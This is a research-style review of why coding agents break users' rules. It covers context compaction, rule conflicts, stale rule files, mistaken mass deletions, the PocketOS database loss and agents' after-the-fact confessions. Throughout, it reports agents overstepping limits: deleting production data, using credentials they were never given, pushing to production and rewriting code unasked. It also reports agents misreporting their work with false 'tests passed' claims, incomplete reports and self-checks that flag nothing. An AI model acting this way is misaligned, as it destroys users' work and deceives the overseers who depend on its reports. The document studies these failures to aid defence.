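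Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

A larger context window reduces the number of compactions. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 went from about 15 compactions per run to about two.

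### How often a lost order leads to a breach

An agent that loses an order doesn't necessarily break it. In the 44 real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Among orders about what not to change, agents violated none of the 6 dropped ones that became relevant again and 1 of the 19 that the summary had kept.

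The program-building benchmark was equally inconclusive. Agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that left it out and after 0.3% of those that kept it. Most of the violations by Claude Opus 4.6 began before the first compaction, so losing a rule in compaction can't have caused them.

These results are compatible with Chen's because the two studies cover different situations. In Chen's tests, the user's next request led straight to the forbidden action. A developer who has said "don't touch the billing folder" usually asks for something else next, so the agent has no reason to open the folder even if compaction has removed the order. Losing an order is most dangerous when nothing else would have stopped the agent's next step. This was the case in Yue's inbox, where the remaining task was to find emails worth deleting.

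### Restating, extracting and pinning

The simplest remedy is to repeat the order after compaction. In the inbox experiment, this more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. But the user has to notice that compaction has happened, and nobody is there to repeat the order when an agent runs unattended overnight.

Wang and colleagues automated the job with a separate small model that reads each message from the user and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the model adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list contained 90.3% of the orders in chats, 93.7% in agent sessions and 95.1% in web research. With the list attached, a model choosing between two possible responses picked the one that obeyed the order 93–96% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone. Random choice would score 50%, so the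 summaries alone had preserved very little of the orders.

The extractor works better than a request in the summary prompt because its model has only one task and sees one message at a time. It was weakest on orders about which actions the agent may take, catching 88% of them. As the paper describes it, the extractor adds new orders and skips duplicates but doesn't remove an order that the user has lifted. For a code freeze, the list would also need a way to record that the freeze is over.

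Chen's remedy, called pinning, stores the exact text of a rule outside the conversation and puts it back after every compaction. None of the seven models broke a pinned rule. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, and pinning still worked when Chen pinned the relevant rule alongside 15 others. Agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation.

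Models can still break pinned rules. When Chen added a fake message saying that a new policy had replaced the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs. Someone also has to identify a rule before it can be pinned, which is easy for a written policy but harder for a remark in the middle of a request.

In Claude Code, copying an order into the top folder's CLAUDE.md has much the same effect, and Anthropic recommends it. A developer who doesn't want to edit the file can run /compact before automatic compaction starts and say what to keep, for example "/compact keep my order not to touch the customers table". Anthropic says the summary then keeps what the user chose instead of what the automatic pass would guess is important. The next automatic compaction won't include that request, so it could drop the order.

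## When a rule in view conflicts with the task or is misread

An agent can still break an order that survives compaction. The user's task may require something the order forbids, or the order may conflict with another rule or a value the model learned in training. The agent may also try to obey but get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking the production database for the test one.

When a ban rules out the user's whole request, agents mostly carry it out anyway, as they did with open-source projects that refuse AI contributions. The outcome is harder to predict when two of the developer's rules conflict.

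### Two rules in one file

McMillan found no detectable effect when a second file contradicted a rule about comments. A conflict in Dhuri's experiment was much more harmful, but only for one agent. Four agents extended small web applications in three steps each, working with a 278-word rule file, a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules, or no file. Hidden tests then checked whether each application met the task's requirements.

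Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict between two instructions in the rule file. One required a unique key on any request that could be retried, and gave payments as an example. Such keys are a common way for a server to recognize a repeated request, perhaps sent because the customer's connection dropped, and avoid charging the customer twice. The other instruction told the agent to implement exactly what each task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for keys.

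Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode followed the task. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the rule about keys and applied it well beyond payments, for instance to a function that issues passwords for programs. The hidden tests never sent a key, so many failed. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed at the final step.

| Agent | No file | Rule file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
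| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI's reading is defensible because, under a third rule, agents had to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, though they were also warned not to invent requirements. Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests, and acknowledges that the tests reflect only one reasonable reading. On the stricter reading, the three high-scoring agents were the ones that broke a rule.

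In 11 of its 36 steps with the rule file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it had written them to fit its own interpretation. In all six projects where its score fell, it mentioned the added key in a message, so a developer who read the messages could have caught the problem.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Codex CLI worked on only 12 projects, once each. The 95% interval for its loss runs from 11 to 53 percentage points. The applications were tiny, with a median of eight hidden tests at the end, so one decision could make half of them fail. Later steps also built on the first step's choice, and the 11 misleading reports came from four projects. The experiment shows that agents can read the same line differently, but not how often Codex CLI would make this choice again.

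### Forbidden shortcuts

Dhuri also gave three of the agents tasks with forbidden shortcuts. In one set of tasks, a service refused the agent's request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. The agent stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of these 45 runs. The filter in front of the test service caught attempts to use a forbidden shortcut in only 5 of 90 runs, all by OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempt in 60 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

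OpenCode made one of its attempts despite two relevant rules. The file told it never to use a credential that it hadn't been given for the task and, by the agent's own account, also required a second person to confirm any destructive call. The agent sent seven requests to a route that purges a calendar, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. The filter blocked all seven, and the agent then noted in its report that it didn't have the required confirmation.

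Agents asked a person before the destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Dhuri meant to run the agents both with and without the filter, but an error in the launch script applied the filter to every run with the rule file and every run with no file. The results therefore don't show whether the rule file changes how often agents get through an unguarded boundary. Only the runs with the neutral file had no filter, and a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. Six of the seven were again OpenCode runs.

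Dhuri also switched off the agents' permission prompts to test the file on its own, and judged the agents' messages without a second reviewer. The low rate of attempts is encouraging, but it comes from 15 runs per condition at each boundary, and the OpenCode results show how much it depends on the agent.

### Rules that oppose a model's values

Even without a rule, models are cautious about some things, such as passwords and personal data. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a rule goes against that caution in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, which puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt. In each run, the agent worked through 12 requests in random order under one rule. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip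 to a notice about regulators.

Each model did ten runs per setup. The table shows which models clearly drifted away from the rule when the comments argued against it.

| What the rule required | What the comments argued for | Models that drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Export user records without anonymizing them | Privacy | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Anonymize user records | More useful data | Grok Code Fast 1 |
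| Write test passwords into the code | Security | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | None |
| Skip a repeated login check to save time | Security | GPT-5 mini |
| Repeat the login check | Speed | None |

Agents broke rules that asked for something risky far more often than rules that protected something. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule requiring it to export raw records when the code had no comments pressuring it, and broke it almost every time when the code had them. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule without such comments.

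Breaches also tended to become more common during a run. GPT-5 mini broke the rule to skip the login check in none of its ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth request. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the rise. But the agent also read more of the comments as it went on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer session from the effect of more persuasion.

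Some of the counts are too high. For the password rule, the scoring program counted any code without one of the supplied passwords as a breach, even if the agent had forgotten the rule. When Saebo and colleagues had another model look for deliberate breaches, it didn't confirm the ones the program had found in runs without comments.

It is also debatable whether the agents should have followed the rule. One comment, signed by a security reviewer, told developers not to put passwords in that file. Another announced a mandatory privacy policy, effective immediately. An agent could reasonably conclude from either that AGENTS.md was out of date. But anyone who can edit the code, including an attacker, can write such a comment, so the agents would have done better to ask the user.

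These results are mildly encouraging for bans on destructive commands. A rule like "Never run migrations on the production database" matches the caution models already tend to show, and the agents mostly followed protective rules even under pressure. Chen's compaction tests also support this, since losing a rule did less harm when models already tended to refuse the action.

But the same caution could lead an agent to break a ban for a protective reason. An agent that finds customers' passwords exposed in the production database might fix the problem immediately instead of asking first. The experiment did not test such a case. It covered only values related to safety, in small projects, with three models from 2025. The behavior of Grok Code Fast 1 is also a reason not to rely on a model's values. It broke the privacy rule and openly told the user that it was exporting records without anonymizing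 them.

### Obeying a rule that is out of date

An agent can also do damage by obeying a rule that no longer fits the project. Many rule files are probably out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had not changed since they were first committed. For 24 days, even the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex CLI repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

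To test how agents handle this, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's print function for progress messages, while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The request didn't mention conventions, and the work involved four or five choices between following the file and matching the code.

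The agents followed the file in 90.1% of these choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. The user had only asked for a feature, but in 20 runs, including those two, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

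This is much higher than the 59.8% compliance that Voria and colleagues measured in public projects. The models are newer, and Xu and Wu designed every task so that the rules applied directly to the code the agent had to write. An agent writing a progress message has to choose how to print it, whereas it can easily overlook a rule about branch names.

The 90.1% is not an error rate, because each convention was the "old" one in some projects and the "new" one in others, so an agent couldn't tell from the convention itself which source was out of date. A team switching to logging may write the new rule before converting the code, and then an agent should follow the file. In that case, it is reasonable to follow the file and report the conflict, as Claude Code did. Rewriting nine files without asking is hard to defend whichever source is out of date.

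As a remedy, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal rule file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and never rewrote existing code. They reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

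But the sentence would lead an agent to write more code in the old style when a team is partway through changing a convention, and it could also weaken a prohibition. Suppose the company in the earlier example has an old deployment script that runs migrations on the production database. An agent could treat that script as existing practice and conclude that it outranks the ban. Xu and Wu tested only coding conventions, so a developer who adopts the sentence would be wise to limit it to those.

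### Does the rank of the text decide?

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' obedience to the roles that harnesses give to text. Harnesses present the rule file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output, and companies train models to rank tool output lower. Claude Code also introduces the file with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written", but that emphasis can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI adds nothing like it and followed the file slightly more often.

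The one-sentence remedy fits this explanation, since the sentence also arrives as an instruction. But it may work simply because it tells the agent how to settle the conflict. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by putting the same sentence in an ordinary project document, so that it reaches the model as tool output, and seeing whether it still works.

The results of Saebo and colleagues are hard to explain by rank alone, because the comments in their projects also reached the model as tool output, yet the model often followed them over a rule in the system prompt. The subject of the conflict probably matters too. There is little reason to prefer logging to print, but there is a reason to reject a rule that exposes personal data. Xu and Wu's results may also reflect this. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to handle money and configuration,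 where a wrong choice can do more harm than an inconsistent progress message.

### Deleting the real files by mistake

An agent can try to follow a clear order and still cause a disaster. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which has since disappeared. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and it completed most of the work, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The trouble began when it had to rebuild a test environment.

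The Russian news report *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there.

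According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. It also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. These figures come from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

It is less certain that the agent broke an explicit order. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that the developer had told the agent to modify only the test copy. Antipov mentions only the request to refresh the copy. If Cross is right, the agent understood the order but mistook other files on the disk for the test copy, so repeating the order in capitals would not have prevented the deletion.

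A more exact order might not have helped either. In the tests by Do and colleagues, agents stopped deleting the wrong file once the request gave the exact path. Here the agent apparently had the right path, but the links led outside that folder. An order to check for links before deleting a folder would have addressed the danger, but the developer would have had to know about it in advance.

An interrupt would have come too late, because the script deleted about 540 files a second and had finished by the time the agent told the developer that something had gone wrong. Asking for approval might not have prevented the loss either, because running a clean-up script on a test folder sounds harmless.

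The dependable protections were permissions and backups set up outside the conversation. An account without permission to change the live project couldn't have deleted it, and a backup the agent couldn't reach would have made it recoverable. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits which files commands can reach, but Antipov points out that on Windows it works only with WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

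Other agents have made similar mistakes about location. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* cites Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, as saying that Codex had reused variables such as $HOME for temporary clean-up and then deleted real user folders.

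$HOME normally points to the user's personal folder. An agent might set it to a temporary folder for one command and then delete "$HOME" in the next. If the change doesn't carry over to the second command, the agent deletes the user's files. OpenAI responded by telling Codex not to reuse such variables, strengthening the automatic checks on risky deletions, and training it further.

### What OpenAI measures

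OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. An agent that finds unexpected changes may revert them to get a clean starting point, deleting work the user never asked it to remove.

To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The company also added instructions to Codex CLI to clarify such conflicts with the user, and built a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes. Yang and colleagues suspect that agents rarely get rewards for holding back, but here OpenAI added one. Because the reward was specifically for leaving the user's edits alone, a model that learns to do so may still break an order not to touch a folder.

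In OpenAI's internal simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively more often than the earlier GPT-5.5. The rates were 0.019% and 0.003%, according to OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). Because OpenAI rounded the smaller figure to a single digit, the increase could be between about fivefold and eightfold.

Both rates are low, but a million cases at the higher rate would include about 190 destructive ones. The figures aren't comparable with the breach rates in experiments such as Chen's, where every test led to a forbidden action. Most of OpenAI's simulated cases presumably gave the model no occasion to destroy anything. The figures also don't measure how often a model disobeys an explicit ban.

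In a passage that Vaughan quotes, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to Sol reading instructions too permissively and assuming that actions are allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Such a model treats anything missing from a list of bans as allowed. For example, a ban on production migrations might not stop it from running a command that resets the database.

A rule that states what is allowed, such as "Write only to the test database, and ask me before writing to any other," leaves less room for misreading. Qu and colleagues tested prompts that stated what the user had authorized and found some support for this approach, though the benefit was much smaller in their larger benchmark. The agent would still need to know which database it was connected to.

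## Agents that state a rule and then break it

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and then listed the rules it had broken. A confession like this doesn't prove that the agent knew better when it acted, because it may have reread the rules afterwards and written a fitting apology. If an agent mentions a rule before it acts, the rule was available to it at that point.

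### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how an AI agent deleted the company's data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the day after it happened. On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. When the agent ran into login details that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

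To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a key that authorizes a program's requests. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data. The agent sent one deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. Crane said the whole thing took nine seconds. The deletion erased the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

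The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data and confirmed this in an email quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Abdelwahab explains in the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

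Other customers couldn't count on this. One customer's volume disappeared on 13 April, and in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told them that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended that window to the API.

The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. They agree that this token gave far more access than its purpose required.

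Some later reports get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used an AWS key, but the command that both Crane and Railway published called Railway's API with a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

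### What the confession shows

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had "violated every principle I was given". It quoted a rule against guessing and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and makes an exception for commands the user explicitly requests.

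Crane takes this as an admission that the agent broke every safety rule it had. But the second rule covers git commands, and the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. The agent counted the deletion as a violation anyway, reasoning that deleting a database is far worse than a force push. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but an agent could follow the rule as written and still delete the volume. The rule against guessing fits better. If the agent did assume that the volume belonged only to staging, it got a fact wrong, as did the agent that followed Windows junctions into a live project.

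The session log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, so those parts of the confession are easy to check. But only something the agent wrote before the deletion could confirm what it had assumed about the volume. The confession also never mentions the token from the unrelated file, without which the agent couldn't have deleted anything.

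An agent writing a confession has the rules, the record of its commands and the user's question in its input. Anyone with the same material could write a similar confession. Under the standard in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's description of its internal state doesn't count as introspection if it can be inferred from the model's earlier output. By that standard, most of the PocketOS confession isn't evidence of what happened inside the model, and nothing supports the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked".

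If a developer asks "Why did you break the rule about production migrations?", the question puts the rule back into the context. The agent can then discuss it fluently even if compaction removed it hours earlier.

### Rules that agents acknowledged first

An agent's acknowledgement of a rule is better evidence when it comes before the violation. In Claude Code issue 27032 on GitHub, *Model ignores CLAUDE.md instructions despite reading them at session start*, chrispicht reports that the agent read and acknowledged the user's rule files when the session began. One rule said that before launching several agents in parallel, the agent must state what it planned to launch and the estimated cost, then wait for approval.

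When the agent entered plan mode, it launched three subagents at once without asking. The user rejected two, but all three had already started, and together they used about 27,000 tokens. The agent had acknowledged the rule, so the rule did load at the start of the session, but that doesn't show it had any influence later, when the agent was deciding how to plan.

The sooner an agent breaks a rule after acknowledging it, the harder it is to argue that the agent had lost the rule. In a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Agent repeatedly ignores user rules and makes changes beyond explicit scope*, a user describes telling the agent to change only one file. The agent acknowledged the limit and immediately changed several files. Crane cites a similar case from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's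 team attributed the December breach to a bug in how plan mode enforced its limits, so even a breach right after an acknowledgement can have a cause outside the model.

Another Cursor thread, *Cursor Agent Knowingly Ignored Global Rules*, is less clear than its title suggests. The user, blooming, had a rule to work only with a local copy of a Supabase database and never push to production. GPT-5.2 Codex was carrying out a plan that GPT-5.2 had written and the user had approved. It ran `npx supabase db push`, which applied migrations to the production database. In its closing summary, the agent reported that this "violates your 'local-only' rule" and told the user to check the remote database.

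The agent mentioned the rule only after breaking it. In the post's title, blooming says that the agent knowingly ignored the rule, but writes in the same post that it "clearly did not look over the rules" first. The agent did start its command with "npx supabase" instead of "supabase", as the same rule required, so it may have followed one line of the rule and missed the next. However, "npx" is also a common way to run such tools. It's also unclear whether the approved plan included the push. If it did, the agent could have taken the approval as permission.

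Cursor's reply in the thread lists general causes, such as long chats, conflicting rules and too many rules, but doesn't establish which applied. It also suggests a hook that blocks the command. The sample hook checks for the exact text "npx supabase db push", so it would miss the same command typed without "npx".

The agent volunteered this report and named the exact command, so the user could check the damage immediately. An admission like this can be useful as an incident report even if it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted.

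### Models that recite rules without applying them

Controlled tests confirm that a model can state a rule correctly and still not follow it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals under a brief with hard limits. A scripted user then repeatedly asked for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, so that its answer couldn't remind it of the limits in later turns.

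Every model could restate the brief, yet the final proposal stretched or broke at least one hard limit in 7.9% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 93.4% with Llama-3.3-70B, with the other five models in between. Claude Opus 4.6 judged these runs. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the exact rates are unreliable. Opus classed most of the cases it flagged as stretches rather than outright violations. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the repeated-request runs they checked, compared with 7.7% when the model wrote its proposal in one go.

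Each final proposal was supposed to include a checklist in which the model checked its own compliance with the constraints. In five of the models, the checklists covered 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken, and the models flagged none of them as a problem. If a developer asks an agent whether it followed the rules, it will probably say yes even if it broke them.

These results concern written proposals, and Kruthof doesn't claim that they carry over to code. Models also broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. Because the brief stayed in the conversation throughout, the models could restate it by copying it, so the test shows only that the text was available and doesn't establish that they used it while writing.

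In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared in every run that they were strongly committed to following the rule, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models made this promise every time, it couldn't help anyone predict in which runs they would break the rule.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 150 hands of poker and, before each decision, write down its estimates and the rule for using them. In 33.4% of its errors, the estimates were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. For example, the model would call a hand "marginal" and play more cautiously than its rule required. In another 37.8%, its estimate of the chance of winning was badly wrong, and the remaining errors were close calls.

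Coding agents can quote a rule and then break it, either by overriding it or by misjudging the situation it applies to, and the quotation looks the same in both cases.

Asking a model about the facts afterwards doesn't establish which facts it used when it acted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined three cases in which an agent in a simple simulated world walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model separately, it correctly reported each time that the direction was blocked. The paper warns that the separate question may bring out information the model hadn't used in its original decision. Similarly, an agent that confesses to breaking a rule may be citing a rule it hadn't used when it acted.

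### How accurate agents' own accounts are

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions, most of them from Claude Code. The reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the agents' actions. A summary can sensibly leave out routine steps, but the share of actions mentioned was no higher in sessions that later needed a human correction. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

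This study measured what reports leave out. The team also tried to measure how often reports make false claims, but the model that judged the claims accepted far more of them than a human reader did, so the team drew no conclusion from that part. A developer who wants to know whether an agent ran a forbidden command should search the log for it, because the closing report may not mention it.

Models also describe their own habits too favourably. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave. In 96.4% of responses, the models chose the answer that they openly admit mistakes when correcting themselves. In actual tasks, they did so 22.9% of the time.

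When models do admit a mistake, an impressive explanation isn't a sign of better judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which text came from a teenager, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain themselves. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, often mentioning stereotypes, but had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

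The way a user asks may also matter. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves changed with the wording of a tool's description, even though the wording was irrelevant to the task. Gemini's and Grok's reports changed even after the models were told to ignore the wording.

Pressure from the user can have a larger effect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) told 15 models that they had made a choice they hadn't made. Nine of them almost always noticed, but under mild social pressure, models gave up their real choice in a median of 91.4% of cases. The choices were between preferences, with no log of actions to check, so the figure doesn't show how often coding agents confess falsely when accused. It is still a reason to ask "What did you run, and when?" instead of "Why did you ignore my rule?"

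Models may have some access to their own workings. Several research teams have found that a model can explain its own internal activity better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from how the models are built and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The dispute is unresolved, but neither position makes an agent's apology a reliable record of why it ran a command.

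### Finding the cause in a transcript

The log is better evidence of the cause than the agent's explanation. The developer should save the log before asking the agent anything, then work through five checks.

| Check | Where to look | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule loaded? | The harness's list of loaded files, or a log of file loads | If not, the model never received it |
| Did a compaction happen between the rule and the breach? | The session log | If not, compaction didn't remove the rule |
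| Did the summary keep the rule, or did the harness reload it? | The summary, and the list of files loaded after it | If neither, the rule was lost |
| Did the agent mention the rule before acting? | Its messages and visible reasoning before the command | A mention shows the rule was available, and what follows may show an override or a misreading |
| Does the breach recur when the rule is restored? | Repeated runs on disposable data | If it stops, the loss probably caused the breach |

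In Claude Code, the developer first has to check with /context whether the rule loaded. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) says the similar /memory command can also list files that don't exist yet, so it doesn't prove that a rule loaded. If a subagent ran the command that broke the rule, the developer also has to check whether the subagent's task description included the rule.

If the agent didn't mention the rule, it probably overlooked it, but this is the weakest of the five inferences because the agent may have considered the rule in reasoning that the log doesn't include. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% of logs contained any of the model's separate reasoning, usually in fragments of about 40 characters.

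Only the last check tests a cause. The developer restarts the work from just before the breach, several times with the rule and several times without it. Chen did this and found that restoring a dropped rule to a summary stopped the breaches entirely. One run without a breach proves little. But suppose the agent breaks the rule in 6 of 10 runs without it and in none of 10 with it. If the rule made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time.

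If the rule was in the context all along, the developer can repeat it in the latest message. If the breaches stop, the agent had probably overlooked the rule. If they continue, the agent is more likely to be overriding or misreading it.

Suppose the company in the earlier example finds that its agent ran the production migration at 3 pm. The rule file loaded at launch, and Claude Code reloaded it after a compaction at 2 pm, so the rule wasn't lost. Just before running the command, the agent wrote, "Production migrations need approval, but the release is due today." This is an override, and the company should block the command. If the agent had written, "This is the test database, so the rule doesn't apply", it would have mistaken the production database for the test one, and separate passwords for the two databases would be the better fix.

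The answer changes if the rule appeared only in a message the developer typed that morning. If the 2 pm summary omitted the rule, the agent no longer had it at 3 pm. Rerunning the task with the rule restored would show whether the omission mattered.

The public evidence on PocketOS is enough to answer only part of this question. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules. If the git rule came from the system prompt, it was almost certainly in the input when the agent deleted the volume, because compaction doesn't remove the system prompt. The rule against guessing was probably there too, if it came from a project rule that always loads. It is therefore unlikely that the agent broke these rules because they were missing from its input.

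The fourth check can't be done because Crane's account includes nothing the agent wrote before the deletion, and the fifth can't be done because the account describes no reruns. The agent may have overlooked the rule against guessing, overridden it, or been so confident about the volume that it didn't treat its assumption as a guess. In any of these cases, a token limited to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo.

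### Whether "knowingly" is the right word

It is reasonable to say that an agent breaks a rule "knowingly" if it writes that the rule forbids an action, gives a reason for an exception and then takes the action. People would say the same of a colleague, and the word needn't imply that the model is conscious or meant any harm.

An agent knowingly breaks a rule only if it takes the rule into account when it acts and is right about what it is doing. The PocketOS agent said it thought it was deleting staging data, so even if its confession is accurate, it didn't knowingly delete a production database. It might still have known it was guessing, but the confession is the only evidence of that. In blooming's case, the agent mentioned the rule only after the push. In issue 27032, the agent had acknowledged the rule at the start of the session, which makes a knowing violation more plausible but doesn't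 show that it took the rule into account when it later acted. The strongest example is the case of the user who asked for changes to one file, because the agent acknowledged the limit right before breaking it.

It is safer to say that an agent broke a rule "with the rule in its context" than to say it did so on purpose, unless the log shows the agent weighing the rule before it acted. A developer who thinks an agent disobeyed on purpose may try to shame it into behaving. The user with the one-file request recorded the breach in a file called note_of_shame.txt, then recorded another in note_of_shame_2.txt during the same session.

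## Issue trackers and forums as evidence

The public knows about many breaches, including the one-file request and its notes of shame, only because a user complained online. A detailed complaint can establish that an agent broke a rule and how, but not how often agents do so, because it doesn't include a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Where the complaints come from

Claude Code users report faults and request features on Anthropic's public issue tracker on GitHub. Only some of these posts are about disobedient agents. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers more than 3,800 bugs from the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The most common symptoms were errors from online services (18.3%), terminal problems (14%) and failed commands (12.7%).

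On Cursor's forum, staff sometimes reply to users' reports with a diagnosis. One staff member traced the "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" breach to a bug in plan mode, which readers couldn't have identified from the user's account alone.

The AI Incident Database catalogues harm from all kinds of AI systems and relies heavily on news reports. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of how agents handle vague instructions, cites the AI Incident Database entry on the deletion of PocketOS's database. The entry's title describes the deletion as something the agent "reportedly" did.

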